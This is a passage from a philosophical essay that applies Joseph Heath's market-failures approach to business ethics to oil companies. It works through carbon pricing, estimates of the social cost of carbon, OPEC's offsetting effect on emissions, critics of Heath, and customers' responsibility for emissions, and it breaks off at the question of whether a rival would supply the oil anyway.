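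Premise 3 is the safest for ordinary purposes. Mintz-Woo, in *Carbon tax ethics* (2023), notes that experts disagree about the right carbon price but widely agree that most existing carbon taxes are too low. The loss can also be inefficient in the strict Pareto sense, even though people born in 2060 can't pay today's drivers to stay at home. People today could burn less oil and, in return, save a little less for the future. With the right balance, everyone would gain, because drivers would get their compensation now and people in 2060 would have a better climate, though somewhat less of other kinds of wealth.

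This works only if other wealth can make up for climate damage. Heath generally accepts that it can, a position known as weak sustainability. In a review, Mintz-Woo says Heath should have given more attention to harms that extra resources may not redress, such as deaths and lost land. If some harms cannot be compensated, carbon emissions are no less serious, but Pareto efficiency is a poor measure of what is wrong with them.

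### Two sales of the same barrel

Premise 4 applies only to some barrels. Suppose a barrel costs $45 to produce and burning it does $43 of climate damage, at $100 a tonne of carbon dioxide. Its full cost is then $88. One buyer values the barrel at $75 and another at $120.

| | First buyer | Second buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | $75 | $120 |
| Cost of production | $45 | $45 |
| Gain to buyer and seller together | $30 | $75 |
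| Climate damage to others | $43 | $43 |
| Net result for everybody | $13 loss | $32 gain |

Without a carbon price, both sales go ahead, because any price between $45 and what the purchase is worth to the buyer leaves buyer and seller better off. If the seller had to pay for the damage, it would not accept less than $88, and only the second buyer would still buy. The first sale happens only because of the market failure, so it is wrong under the theory. The second sale would happen anyway and leaves people better off in total, so it is acceptable under the theory on grounds of efficiency.

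The example leaves out the emissions from extraction and refining. Including them would raise the damage to $52.50, which would make the first sale worse without changing either verdict.

Heath's reasons for the rule "minimize negative externalities" therefore imply that firms should reduce an externality until reducing it further would cost more than the damage it prevents. Reducing externalities to zero would mean also cancelling the second sale, which would prevent $43 of damage but result in a net loss of $32.

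Heath also describes the wrong in another way, which gives a different answer. In his 2007 article, he tells managers to ask whether a profitable strategy lowers costs or merely displaces them without compensation. Both sales displace $43 of costs onto people who receive nothing, so the second seller is also at fault by this test, even though the sale is worth making.

### Stop selling, imitate a carbon price, or don't obstruct one

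The argument's conclusion allows three views of what an oil company should do. The most demanding is that it must stop selling oil until governments price carbon. Some of Heath's phrases suggest this view. The 2023 rule begins with "refrain from", and the 2007 article lists taking advantage of externalities among the primary forms of unethical conduct. But stopping all sales would prevent the $120 sale along with the $75 one. A theory that permits profit for the sake of efficiency can't easily require this, and Heath's "or at least minimize" suggests that he doesn't want it to.

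A second view, which fits the purpose of the rules best, is that the company should act as if carbon were properly priced. Von Kriegstein summarises the approach, "very roughly", as a duty to behave as if an ideal set of regulations were in force. According to Heath's 2021 book, the ideal regulation for climate change is a carbon price that matches the social cost of carbon. Together, these imply that an oil company should sell only the barrels it would sell under such a price and leave the rest in the ground, though Heath does not put it this way in any of the works discussed here.

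An oil company can't know what each barrel is worth to the person who finally burns it, but it knows the market price, and nobody willingly pays more for a barrel than it is worth to them. So the company could count $43 of damage per barrel as one of its own costs and produce only the barrels that would still make money. With Brent crude at about $93, those are the barrels that cost no more than $50 to produce. A year earlier, when the price was $64, the limit would have been about $21.

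On these figures, a company with a barrel that costs $45 to produce should have left it in the ground in December 2025 but may sell it in December 2026, although the climate damage is the same. This is because high oil prices, even when a war causes them, discourage the less valuable uses of oil, much as a carbon tax would. If the company also counted the emissions from extraction and refining, it shouldn't sell the barrel in December 2026 either, so the answer can depend on a few dollars. This is a serious difficulty because the company also has to choose which estimate of the social cost of carbon to use.

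The least demanding view is that a company may sell what it likes as long as it doesn't obstruct carbon pricing. Heath's 2007 rule against opposing corrective laws clearly includes this duty. An oil company that lobbied to block a well-designed carbon tax would breach it, even if the company broke no law and told no lies. But Heath can't have meant it to be the only duty. He calls the campaigns against rules such as the ban on leaded petrol "doubly unethical" because the firms exploited market failures, which was wrong regardless of the lobbying, and then spent money to entrench them.

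A firm might still fall back on the third view when restraint would ruin it. Heath accepts that pressure from rivals can excuse a firm for breaking his rules, though not justify it, and von Kriegstein adds that such a firm must at least not lobby against effective regulation. So the texts best support a duty to imitate a carbon price and, at a minimum, a duty not to obstruct one. That minimum has less support in Heath's latest book, published in 2023, than in his earlier work because, according to Mejia and Mass, the book does not cover relations between firms and the state.

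### Whether paying makes emissions acceptable

The usual case for a carbon price is utilitarian. If people have to pay for the damage their emissions do, they will emit only when the benefit is larger than the damage, and total welfare will be higher. Heath's 2021 book defends the same policy on contractualist grounds. As Mintz-Woo's review explains, Heath sees a market economy as a system that people contribute to and take from. Those who contribute get money, which is a credit for taking something later. A price shows how much the buyer is taking from others.

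This system fails when emissions are unpriced. A driver who buys a barrel's worth of fuel pays for the labour and steel that went into it, but also imposes $43 of climate damage on other people without compensating them. This breaches reciprocity, and a carbon price corrects it. In a passage that Mintz-Woo quotes in *Carbon tax ethics*, Heath describes the result as "ensuring that no one is taking advantage of anyone else by overconsuming". People who have paid the full social cost of their emissions have met their obligations and may emit.

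The utilitarian and contractualist cases for carbon pricing differ over the $120 sale. The utilitarian needs the carbon price only to change what people do, and the second buyer would buy with or without it. For the contractualist, the payment itself matters, because the second buyer gets $120 of value while somebody else loses $43, and without a payment one person is still taking advantage of another. An oil company that used a $43 carbon cost in its planning but paid nobody would sell the right amount of oil and still breach reciprocity.

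Heath's other commitments have similar implications. According to the review, he would accept new regulations only if they make some people better off and actually leave nobody worse off. A gain that could in theory compensate the losers is not enough. By that standard, neither unpriced sale would pass, because each costs strangers $43. But *What's the Point of Efficiency?* describes Heath as settling for mutually beneficial exchanges when full efficiency cannot be achieved. If "mutually" covers only the buyer and the seller, both sales pass.

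Mintz-Woo has two objections to the argument from reciprocity. The smaller one is that the economy seems to be a collection of separate dealings, not a large pool that people contribute to and draw from. Someone who works for a wage, for example, does a job for a particular employer, who pays them for it. Mintz-Woo thinks the economy really does work this way.

The larger objection comes from the philosopher Brian Barry. Contractualism of this kind relies on people being able to benefit one another. If drivers today give up some fuel, much of the benefit will go to people not yet born, who can never do anything for the drivers in return. Heath answers that reciprocity can be indirect. People who receive a benefit can pass one on to someone else instead of repaying the giver, so each generation can do its part by looking after the next.

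Mintz-Woo replies with an example. Someone sends a basket of goods down a river, and the grateful person who finds it sends another basket further downstream to a third person. This is kind, but it isn't reciprocity, because nothing can come back up the river. Someone who leaves a penny in a tray by a shop's till, by contrast, might one day need a penny and find one there. With climate change, no later generation can send anything back. Mintz-Woo concludes that Heath has given up mutual advantage for something more like total advantage, which is close to utilitarianism.

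The objection seems right about reciprocity. Heath could point out that generations overlap, so a driver who is thirty now will be in their sixties in 2060 and will depend on younger people. That gives the old and the young something to exchange. But carbon dioxide keeps warming the climate for centuries, and today's drivers will never meet most of the people it harms.

However, selling fuel whose carbon emissions are unpriced is more like helping to tip waste into a river than like sending a basket. Most people would condemn helping to tip the waste without first asking whether anybody downstream could offer something in return. This preserves the conclusion that emitters should pay, but it creates a problem for Heath because it relies on a duty not to harm people, and he wanted to derive the rules of business from mutual benefit. If he relies on total advantage instead, he loses his reason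 to insist on payment for the $120 sale.

### Managers or shareholders

Heath originally presented these duties as a professional code for managers, like the codes for doctors and lawyers. Von Kriegstein, who is sympathetic to the approach, thinks they don't belong in a professional code. On Heath's account, professions exist because clients have to trust experts whose work they can't judge. Shareholders have to trust managers in this way, which explains why managers owe them loyalty, but not why managers should owe the public an efficient market. A prosecutor also knows far more about the law than the defendant and can do them great harm, but isn't working for the defendant and has no professional duty to look after their interests.

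According to von Kriegstein, the duty falls first on shareholders, since they seek to gain from competition and may do so only in ways that fit the reasons for having a market. Managers inherit the duty because owners can't authorise wrongdoing, as in Berkey's insulation example. It would be strange if only managers had the duty, because shareholders could then exploit a market failure themselves but not hire someone to do it for them.

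With this change, the head of an oil company can no longer excuse wrongdoing by saying that loyalty to the owners conflicted with a separate duty to the market and outweighed it. On von Kriegstein's view the two duties can't conflict, because a loyal agent doesn't involve the owners in wrongdoing. An executive who sells the $75 barrel has therefore failed the shareholders as well as the farmer, even if the sale makes the shareholders richer.

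Someone who holds oil shares through a pension fund may be surprised to have such a duty, and can hardly work out which barrels meet the standard. Von Kriegstein answers that shareholders can rely on managers for this, just as they rely on them to run the business, and that managers should assume their shareholders have consciences unless told otherwise. He also expects many boards to accept lower profits from a manager who doesn't want to run "that kind of company". That is plausible when the dubious practice is a small part of the business, but less so for an oil company that would have to leave many of its profitable barrels in the ground. Von Kriegstein himself cites research suggesting that stock markets don't react even to known ethical violations. He leaves open how closely investors must watch their managers, and what they should do if they discover that a company is acting wrongly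 in their name.

Heath has since moved in the same direction. Mejia and Mass say that his 2023 book extends the approach from professional managers to anyone who takes part in a capitalist economy. This makes the most practical difference when the shareholder is a government. The Saudi state owns most of Saudi Aramco, so on von Kriegstein's view the state has the duty first and Aramco's managers inherit it. Unlike a pension saver, the state could also price carbon at home, and would not have to guess what an ideal regulator would do.

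## How much a company must hold back when nobody sets the price

Heath's rule to "minimize" negative externalities most plausibly means that an oil company should act as if governments had priced carbon properly, rather than stop selling oil. To do that, the company has to know the proper price, and some of Heath's critics doubt that it can.

### The polluted river

In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue imagine a firm that saves money by dumping toxic waste into a river. Its customers live downstream, and the waste harms their health. The efficient amount of waste may still be more than zero, because dumping also makes the firm's goods cheaper, and the customers might prefer a slightly dirty river and low prices to a clean river and high ones. To find the efficient amount, the firm would have to know exactly how its customers trade off health against money.

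A firm that dumps waste in a river could try to find out how much to hold back by paying people to put up with the waste. If somebody clearly owned the river and bargaining were easy, the two sides would settle on an amount and a price. In practice, ownership is often unclear and bargaining with a whole town is hard, so the firm will probably offer too much or too little. Endörfer and Larue conclude that Heath's duty is too demanding, because firms would have to act on a price they could learn only from a working market.

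Heath could require only that each sale benefit both buyer and seller, but Endörfer and Larue think this rule would be too weak. A monopolist's customers are still better off than if they had bought nothing, so the rule would allow the overcharging that Heath wants to forbid.

Carbon is an easier case than the river in some ways. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Texas does the same climate damage as a tonne from Norway, and the company can use one damage figure per tonne for every barrel. It also knows from the market price what oil is worth to buyers. The only figure it lacks is the damage per tonne, which economists have spent decades estimating. Nobody has managed to do the same for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

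Carbon is harder in another way, because a farmer in 2060 can't tell us how much money they would accept for their losses, as the people by the river could. Somebody else has to decide how much those losses count, which is partly a moral question.

### What a tonne of carbon dioxide costs

To estimate the social cost of carbon, economists run a model of the economy and the climate twice, the second time with extra emissions. They convert the extra warming into each future year's losses, such as deaths and failed harvests, and add these up, usually giving less weight to later losses.

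The results vary a lot. Lint Barrage and William Nordhaus published a fairly low estimate in 2024, using the latest version of Nordhaus's DICE model. Kevin Rennert and colleagues published a much higher one in *Nature* in 2022, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) settled on a similar figure in 2023. Derek Lemoine's 2021 estimate, which allows for uncertainty about how bad warming will be, is higher still. A 2024 working paper by Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig gives a figure several times larger than any of these.

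| Estimate | Damage per tonne | Damage per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus | $66 | $35 |
| Rennert and colleagues | $185 | $97 |
| EPA | $190 | $100 |
| Lemoine | $250 | $131 |
| Bilal and Känzig | over $1,000 | over $525 |

Each of these central figures also has a wide range around it. Rennert and colleagues put 90% of their results between $44 and $413.

Much of the disagreement is about the discount rate, the rate at which future losses count for less. As Mintz-Woo explains, economists usually build it from two parts:

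discount rate = pure time preference + (elasticity × growth in consumption)

Pure time preference is how much less people's welfare counts merely because they live later. The elasticity measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. Suppose pure time preference is 0.5%, consumption grows by 1.5% a year and the elasticity is 1. The discount rate is then 2%, and a loss of $1,000 in a hundred years counts as $138 today. If the elasticity is 2, the rate is 3.5%, and the same loss counts as $32. The two results differ only because of a judgement about how much less a dollar matters to people who will probably be richer. Mintz-Woo regards this as a value judgement, which seems right, since no measurement of the climate could settle it.

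Official American guidance from 2003 set default discount rates of 3% and 7%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*. At 7%, the $1,000 loss counts as little more than a dollar. The guidance also directed agencies to focus on damage within the United States, and the first Trump administration used it to bring the official figure down to a few dollars a tonne. Mintz-Woo points out that even worldwide estimates can understate losses in poor countries, because people there can pay less to avoid them. Some economists correct for this by giving extra weight to a poor person's dollar, which raises the estimate.

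Another source of disagreement is the damage function, the part of the model that converts warming into economic losses. In Barrage and Nordhaus's model, 3 °C of warming reduces world output by about 3%. Bilal and Känzig looked at how output varied with global temperature, not just local temperatures, and concluded that 1 °C of warming reduces it by about 12%. If they are right, earlier models missed most of the damage. Their method has to separate the effect of a warm year from everything else that affected the world economy that year, so it is probably too soon to rely on their estimate.

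Even unlikely catastrophes matter too. Suppose a tonne will most likely do $100 of damage, but there is a 5% chance that the climate is far more fragile than expected and the damage is $2,000. The average is then $195, nearly double the most likely figure. Rennert and colleagues left out most of the tipping points that could cause such damage, so their estimate may be too low.

An American company can no longer get a figure from its government. In May 2025, Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, told agencies that the government no longer maintained a standard estimate. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) says that even agencies that have to count emissions should not put a money value on the damage, because the uncertainties are too great. It lists the discount rate, future economic growth and whether human emissions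 are changing the climate at all among them. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that the guidance revoked the EPA's figure of $190.

The EPA followed the new policy in February 2026, when it repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It claimed the repeal would leave Americans up to $1 trillion better off over 25 years, but its estimate left out the climate damage and most of the fuel savings that drivers would lose. *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), by economists at Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, counted both and found that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles alone would cost at least $700 billion by 2050.

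Leaving the damage out of the calculation has the same effect as setting it at zero, and zero is further from the evidence than any figure in the table. Clark is right that the estimates are uncertain, but the uncertainty about catastrophes is, if anything, a reason for a higher figure.

### One new oil field

Oil companies can already apply such estimates through an internal carbon price, which is a charge per tonne of emissions that a company includes when it judges an investment but does not pay to anyone.

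Suppose a company is considering an oil field of 100 million barrels. Developing and running it will cost $45 a barrel, including a normal return for investors, and the company expects to sell the oil at $70. Without a carbon charge, the field earns $25 a barrel above that return. A charge would reduce this surplus by an amount that depends on the price per tonne and on which emissions the company counts.

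| Internal price per tonne | Counting extraction only (60 kg a barrel) | Counting all emissions (525 kg a barrel) |
|---|---|---|
| $21, the world average carbon price | $24 profit | $14 profit |
| $66, Barrage and Nordhaus | $21 profit | $10 loss |
| $100 | $19 profit | $28 loss |
| $190, EPA | $14 profit | $75 loss |

If the company counts only the emissions from extraction, the field passes at every price in the table, and even at $400 a tonne. If it counts all the emissions, the field fails above about $48 a tonne. All five estimates above are higher than that, so the company can conclude, without knowing the right price, that on Heath's theory it shouldn't develop this field. A field that cost $15 a barrel would be harder to judge, because it would fail only above $105 a tonne.

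This largely answers the river objection. Even when a duty is impossible to follow exactly, what it requires can be clear in many cases, much as a driver can know that 60 miles an hour is too fast for a school street without knowing the ideal speed.

The internal carbon prices that oil companies use are mostly forecasts of what governments will charge, and companies usually apply them to emissions from their own operations. In 2020, BP raised the carbon price it assumed for 2030 from $40 to $100 a tonne. The new price is close to a fair estimate of the damage, but it would add only $6 to the cost of an average barrel if applied to extraction alone.

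The New York trial over Exxon's accounting for climate regulation showed how the company used internal carbon prices. It used one set of figures, rising to as much as $80 a tonne by 2040 in rich countries, to estimate how climate policy would affect demand for oil. It used another set, often lower, for what it might have to pay on its own projects. Both sets were forecasts of policy, not estimates of the damage from emissions, so a company that expected no government ever to price carbon could reasonably set both at zero. Outsiders also rarely learn which projects an internal price has stopped, so it is hard to tell how much difference these prices make.

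Acting as if carbon were priced raises a further difficulty. At $190 a tonne, a barrel does about $100 of damage, which is more than the $93 that Brent crude cost in December 2026. A company that counted all of that damage couldn't justify selling any oil at that price, even if the oil cost nothing to extract. But if every company held back, scarcity would raise the price, perhaps to $130. A barrel that cost $20 to produce would then be worth selling again, because the remaining buyers, such as ambulance services, would be those who valued it most.

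So the company could ask which barrels are worth selling now, while its rivals ignore the damage, or which it would sell if everybody had to pay for it. Heath tells firms to behave as though markets were working properly, which suggests the second test, but his concern for efficiency suggests the first. On these figures, the $45 field fails both tests. A $20 field passes only the second, and it's unclear from Heath's theory which test the company should use.

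### When market failures offset each other

When OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states, holds back output, it also holds back emissions. If every barrel cost $20 to produce and did $52 of climate damage, the efficient price would be $72. Competition would push the price down to $20, and people would burn far too much oil. A cartel that kept the price at $64 would be overcharging by any normal standard, but it would bring sales much closer to the efficient level. If it kept the price at $93, sales would fall below that level, and a company that undercut it would be doing some good.

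*Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2024) estimated how large this effect has been. It used data on the costs and reserves of about 41,000 oil fields to simulate a competitive market from 1970 to 2021, in which the cheapest fields produced first. Oil was far cheaper in the simulation. In 1980 it cost about $11 a barrel, while the actual price was about $95. People therefore burned more of it, and emissions over the whole period were 67.7 billion tonnes higher, about four years' worth of emissions from oil at the 2021 rate.

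The cartel also did some harm to the climate. OPEC's oil is cheap to extract and on average cleaner to produce, so when OPEC held it back, oil from dirtier fields elsewhere replaced part of it. At $250 a tonne, Asker and colleagues value the benefit of burning less oil at $5.6 trillion and the harm from using dirtier fields at $1.5 trillion. The net gain of about $4.1 trillion is larger than their estimate of market power's other costs to the world economy.

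The gain would be only about $1.6 trillion at $100 a tonne. The model also assumes that oil left in the ground will be extracted later, so much of the benefit may come from delaying emissions. And the study leaves out the money the cartel moved from oil-importing countries to exporting ones, which matters a great deal in judging whether OPEC was fair. Still, the study is good evidence that removing one market failure in oil can make another much worse.

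The philosopher Michael Bennett uses the same example against Heath in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy* (2022), arguing that the result would probably have been worse if oil producers had refused on ethical grounds to form a cartel. Heath had already replied to critics who raised this kind of problem, comparing them to medical students who hear hoofbeats and think of zebras instead of horses. He argued that pollution and price-fixing are almost always bad, so firms needn't worry much about exotic cases where one cancels out the other. Bennett agrees that such rules of thumb usually work, but points out that the two failures Heath mentions occur together in oil, which is hardly an exotic case because it is one of the world's largest industries.

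Etye Steinberg draws a stronger conclusion. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, argues in three steps:

1. The conditions of perfect competition do not hold in the real world.
2. When some of the conditions fail, meeting as many of the others as possible does not produce the most efficient result.
3. So nobody can draw any substantive ethical guidelines from Heath's approach.

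The first premise is true. The second is true if it means that meeting more of the conditions isn't guaranteed to help, which is what the theory of the second best shows. But the conclusion doesn't follow. Although a manager can't work out the right action from a list of conditions alone, they can still sometimes find out whether a particular sale does more good than harm. Asker and colleagues did something similar for a whole industry. Bennett also thinks that efficiency remains a coherent aim, and that the second-best problem only makes it harder to know how to achieve it.

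For the new field, the problem is smaller than Steinberg suggests. The company's test uses the market price, which already includes any increase caused by OPEC, so the company doesn't have to work out how large that increase is.

The price of crude doesn't reflect other distortions. If drivers pay $60 in fuel duty on a barrel's worth of petrol, the fuel is worth at least $60 more to them than the oil company receives, so a test based on the price of crude will be too strict. If a gas company holds back production, power stations may burn more coal, which is dirtier and often has no carbon price either, so emissions could rise. Steinberg's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the rule "minimize negative externalities" when a company applies it to its own product and ignores what people will use instead. But it doesn't show that efficiency gives no guidance.

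### Avoiding severe harm

Endörfer and Larue keep Heath's idea that the rules of the market must be acceptable to everyone they affect, but drop the requirement that firms try to make markets efficient. In their view, firms may make any deal that they and their customers expect to benefit from, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly and don't exploit market failures that foreseeably put severe, unjustifiable burdens on third parties. The last requirement is the severe-harm constraint.

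In their example, workers near a steel mill might reasonably accept some air pollution in return for good jobs, provided the level doesn't threaten their health. Whether that level is efficient doesn't matter. But they couldn't rationally accept a labour market whose only jobs paid less than they needed to live on, even if economists proved the wage efficient. Each person has to be able to accept the arrangement, so a large total gain can't make up for ruining somebody.

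The constraint protects people whom Heath's theory struggles to include. Endörfer and Larue say that markets must be justifiable to everyone who takes part in them now or will later, so a farmer in 2060 counts, even though the farmer can do nothing for today's drivers. The constraint also applies to firms that contribute to a market failure only indirectly, and to firms that should have known about the harm even if they didn't. An oil company can't plausibly say it didn't foresee climate damage, since Exxon's own scientists accurately forecast warming decades ago.

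The new field is hard to judge because it isn't clear whether its share of the harm counts as severe. Burning its 100 million barrels would emit about 52 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. On the proportions that Asker and colleagues use, this would warm the planet by about 25 millionths of a degree. At $100 a tonne, the damage would come to more than $5 billion. Split equally among everybody alive today, that is about 66 cents each, which isn't a severe burden, but the damage won't fall equally, and climate change as a whole will ruin some people. Endörfer and Larue's words about indirect contributions read as if the constraint applies to any contribution to a severe harm, in which case the field probably violates it unless there is a good justification. Almost no oil field would violate the constraint if it applied only to severe harm that one project causes by itself.

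"Unjustifiable" is vague too. A barrel does the same damage whether it fuels an ambulance or a weekend flight, so the two uses differ only in their benefits. The company must then weigh the buyer's benefit against the farmer's loss, which is close to the calculation the constraint was supposed to avoid. The answer might also depend on where the oil field is. A country where many people have no electricity could have a stronger case for developing one than Norway does. Endörfer and Larue describe their proposal as a sketch and don't say how to compare such claims. They suggest that regulators can help decide which market failures are tolerable, but a company can't rely on that help if its government refuses to consider the damage.

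### Taking guidance from the public

Bennett keeps Heath's theory and asks who should settle the questions it leaves open. Some are factual, such as how much damage a tonne of emissions does. Others would remain even if managers knew every fact. For example, cheap oil is better for a poor commuter but worse for a farmer in 2060. Several outcomes can be Pareto-efficient, some favouring the commuter and others the farmer, so managers can't use efficiency alone to decide between them.

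Like Friedman, Bennett worries that managers who answer such questions by themselves are making political decisions without a mandate. But Bennett thinks they should take guidance from democratic processes rather than go back to maximising profit within the law. These processes include government decisions and the wider public debate among campaigners, journalists, academics and citizens.

A legislature eventually reaches a decision, but it rarely considers what one company should do, and the lack of a law doesn't show that legislators approve of a company's conduct. Public debate addresses particular companies and products but never ends in a vote. Bennett expects managers to rely more on public debate than on legislation, because laws leave so much undecided.

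An example is the pneumonia vaccine, which only Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline were making in 2015. Heath's theory didn't settle whether the companies should use their large profits for more research or for lower prices, or which buyers should get the lower prices. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, campaigned for cheaper doses for humanitarian emergencies, and the companies eventually agreed to let aid organisations buy the vaccine at the lowest price in the world. As Bennett admits, this looks more like giving in to pressure than seeking guidance, but the public argument did produce an answer that the theory had not.

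For the new field, a company could take its carbon price from a public process instead of choosing whichever estimate suited it. The discount rate and the weight given to a poor person's dollar are moral choices, and a geologist or chief executive has no special authority to make them. A national carbon price near the social cost of carbon, or a law limiting total emissions, would be a good starting point. If the debate focused on the field itself, the company would also have to listen to the people campaigning against it.

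In the United States, the company would get conflicting guidance. The elected government wants more drilling and has told its agencies not to put a value on climate damage, while many campaigners, states and cities want the opposite. The current federal policy probably falls outside Bennett's proposal, so a manager can't infer from the two together that the democratic carbon price is now zero. Bennett asks managers to defer to the public on how to interpret Heath's duties, and takes no position on whether they should obey demands that conflict with those duties. A duty to minimise harm can be interpreted as requiring a price of $66 or $190 a tonne, but not as allowing the company to ignore the harm.

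The larger problem is that no country's public includes most of the people the oil will harm, because many live abroad and many aren't born yet. Bennett tells managers to allow for people whom the public debate leaves out, and to be suspicious of apparent public support, since fossil fuel companies have paid for groups that only looked like grassroots movements. This advice is sensible, but a manager who follows it has to decide how much to correct the debate and in whose favour. Where the public is genuinely split, Bennett accepts that managers must use their own judgement to choose among the options the debate has left open. For the $45 field, those options could include both drilling and leaving the oil in the ground.

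## Whether customers and rivals lessen an oil company's responsibility

The company with the $45 field may accept that its oil would do more damage than it is worth and still want to drill. Its managers can point out that customers choose to burn the oil, that a rival will probably supply it if the company doesn't, and that a company holding back alone may not survive. The point about rivals matters most for the field because it changes how much damage the company can prevent.

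### Customers burn the fuel

Companies sort their emissions into three groups, called scopes. Scope 1 is what a company emits itself, such as from its rigs and refineries. Scope 2 is what others emit to make the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 is everything else in the supply chain, which for an oil company is mostly the carbon dioxide from customers burning its products. When Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell, it put Scopes 1 and 2 together at 5% of Shell's emissions, according to the judgment of the Hague Court of Appeal (2024).

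The same tonne of carbon dioxide can appear in several companies' accounts. When a lorry burns Shell's diesel, the emissions are Scope 1 for the haulage firm and Scope 3 for both Shell and the supermarket whose goods it is carrying. Responsibility can overlap in the same way. If two burglars carry a piano out of a house together, each is guilty of the whole burglary. So even if drivers are responsible for burning fuel, the oil company may also be responsible.

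Defenders of the companies often reply that customers get most of the benefit from fossil fuels. Worstall, in *The fault is not in our suppliers but ourselves*, puts the customers' share at 97%, crediting the figure to Nordhaus, and concludes that customers are responsible for the damage too. The figure probably comes from Nordhaus's 2004 study of innovation across the American economy, which found that innovators kept only about 2% of the gains. That study wasn't about oil, and governments alone collect around half of the oil industry's revenue.

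But even if customers get nearly all of the benefit on average, the company can easily gain more than the customer on the sales that Heath's theory condemns, which are those that a full carbon price would prevent. A driver who would pay $300 for a barrel's worth of fuel gains $230 when it costs $70, but that sale would go ahead even under a full carbon price. A buyer who would pay only $75 gains $5 at the same price, while a company that produced the barrel for $45 gains $25.

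The Breakthrough Institute's *There Are No Villains in Climate Change* (2023) makes a better case for the companies. Governments own more than half of the world's oil production. In 2019, countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, burned 302 exajoules of fossil fuels, against 187 in the OECD. Until recently there were few affordable alternatives. Solar electricity cost about $400 a megawatt-hour in 2010 and around $70 by the time the institute wrote. Exxon is not to blame for a Nigerian hospital's diesel generator, and better behaviour by oil companies in Houston would not have ended the use of oil.

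These facts show that private oil companies didn't cause climate change by themselves, and that much of the fuel was worth burning. They don't lessen a company's responsibility for selling oil to people who would hardly miss it. The company also has choices that its customers lack. A commuter with no bus has to buy petrol this week, whereas an oil company decides years ahead which fields to develop. Once a field is developed, its running costs are low, so the company has a strong incentive to keep selling for decades at prices that cleaner alternatives struggle to match. The Hague Court of Appeal described this effect, known as carbon lock-in, and noted that Shell had not disputed that it can occur.

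Shell told the court that it had no control over its Scope 3 emissions, because end users decide what to burn and how much. It also argued that being held responsible for those emissions would make it liable for other people's lawful acts. The judges rejected both arguments. Shell had set Scope 3 targets for itself, which makes little sense if it has no influence, and any duty it had would concern its own conduct. That seems right, because the company decides how much fuel to sell, even though the harm depends on what the buyer does next.

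Other courts have also required companies or governments to consider customers' emissions. *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (Sarliève, 2026) reports that a Paris court ruled in June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas. Norway's Supreme Court unanimously held in November 2026 that the state must assess the emissions from burning a field's fuel before approving the field, according to the court's summary of the case, *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (2026).

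The Norwegian judges also ruled, by six votes to five, that the state must consider those emissions together with those from other approved Norwegian projects. The state hadn't done this for the Breidablikk and Tyrving fields or the Yggdrasil area, so the majority found the approvals invalid. This makes it harder to approve a long series of fields on the ground that each one warms the planet by only a few millionths of a degree. But the state may still approve the fields once it has studied these emissions as required. The companies were not parties to the case and don't automatically lose their permits.

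### Tracing the damage to particular companies

In 2013 Richard Heede traced emissions back to the companies that produced the fuel. He combined each producer's output with standard figures for the emissions from a barrel of oil or a tonne of coal. Mintz-Woo reports that Heede found 90 producers, which he named the carbon majors, accounted for 63% of all estimated human-caused emissions up to 2010. The think tank InfluenceMap now maintains the data. Its January 2026 update linked just over half of the fossil carbon dioxide emitted in 2024 to 32 companies, down from 36 the year before.

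Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated the losses due to each company's emissions. They simulated the world's temperature over time, then ran the simulation again without one company's carbon dioxide and methane. For example, without the emissions traced to Chevron, the world in 2020 would have been about 0.025 °C cooler.

They then used 80 simulations from detailed climate models to work out how much that warming raised temperatures on each region's five hottest days of the year. Finally, they applied an estimate of how hot days affect economic growth. In tropical regions, each extra degree on those five days cuts growth by more than one percentage point. The economy recovers within two or three years, so the losses don't keep compounding. They ran this last calculation 10,000 times to reflect the uncertainty at every stage.

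| Company | Losses from extreme heat, 1991–2020 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | $2.05 trillion | $0.85–3.64 trillion |
| Gazprom | $2.00 trillion | $0.83–3.55 trillion |
| Chevron | $1.98 trillion | $0.79–3.57 trillion |
| ExxonMobil | $1.91 trillion | $0.77–3.43 trillion |
| BP | $1.45 trillion | $0.59–2.60 trillion |

The 111 companies in the study together account for $28 trillion in losses, half of it from state-owned companies. These figures cover only extreme heat, and floods, storms and rising seas would add to them. The losses are concentrated in hot countries, many of them poor, while four of the five companies in the table are headquartered in Europe, Russia or the United States.

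This is good evidence against the old defence that nobody can connect a particular company to a particular loss, but much weaker evidence about blame. Callahan and Mankin's method attributes about $834 billion of heat damage to each one per cent of the world's emissions since 1850, whichever group of emitters was responsible. It attributes $1.98 trillion to Chevron, and would attribute nearly the same amount to everyone who ever burned Chevron's fuel, taken as a group, so it can't show which of them should have acted differently.

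The size of the share also depends on when the counting starts. A company behind 5% of emissions would be responsible for $4.2 trillion of heat losses counting from 1850, $3.3 trillion from 1977, when Exxon's scientists made their first successful projection of warming, and $2.5 trillion from 1990. The choice of date can't be settled by physics because it depends on what makes a company responsible. Someone who thinks people are to blame only for harm they could have foreseen will prefer a later date, and someone who thinks a company should pay for its damage regardless of fault may prefer 1850.

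Callahan and Mankin don't estimate what people gained from the fuel. They compare oil companies to a drug manufacturer, which is liable for failing to warn about side effects even if the drug does good. But the comparison supports liability for hiding the danger more than for selling the product, because a manufacturer that gives proper warnings may usually go on selling a useful drug. Dartmouth's interview *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* similarly calls the mix of attribution and concealment a "critical combination" for lawsuits.

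### Whether a rival would supply the oil anyway

The replacement claim is that a company achieves nothing by holding back, because a rival will sell the same thing. Economists can test this claim for oil because a company that withholds a barrel affects everyone else only through the price.

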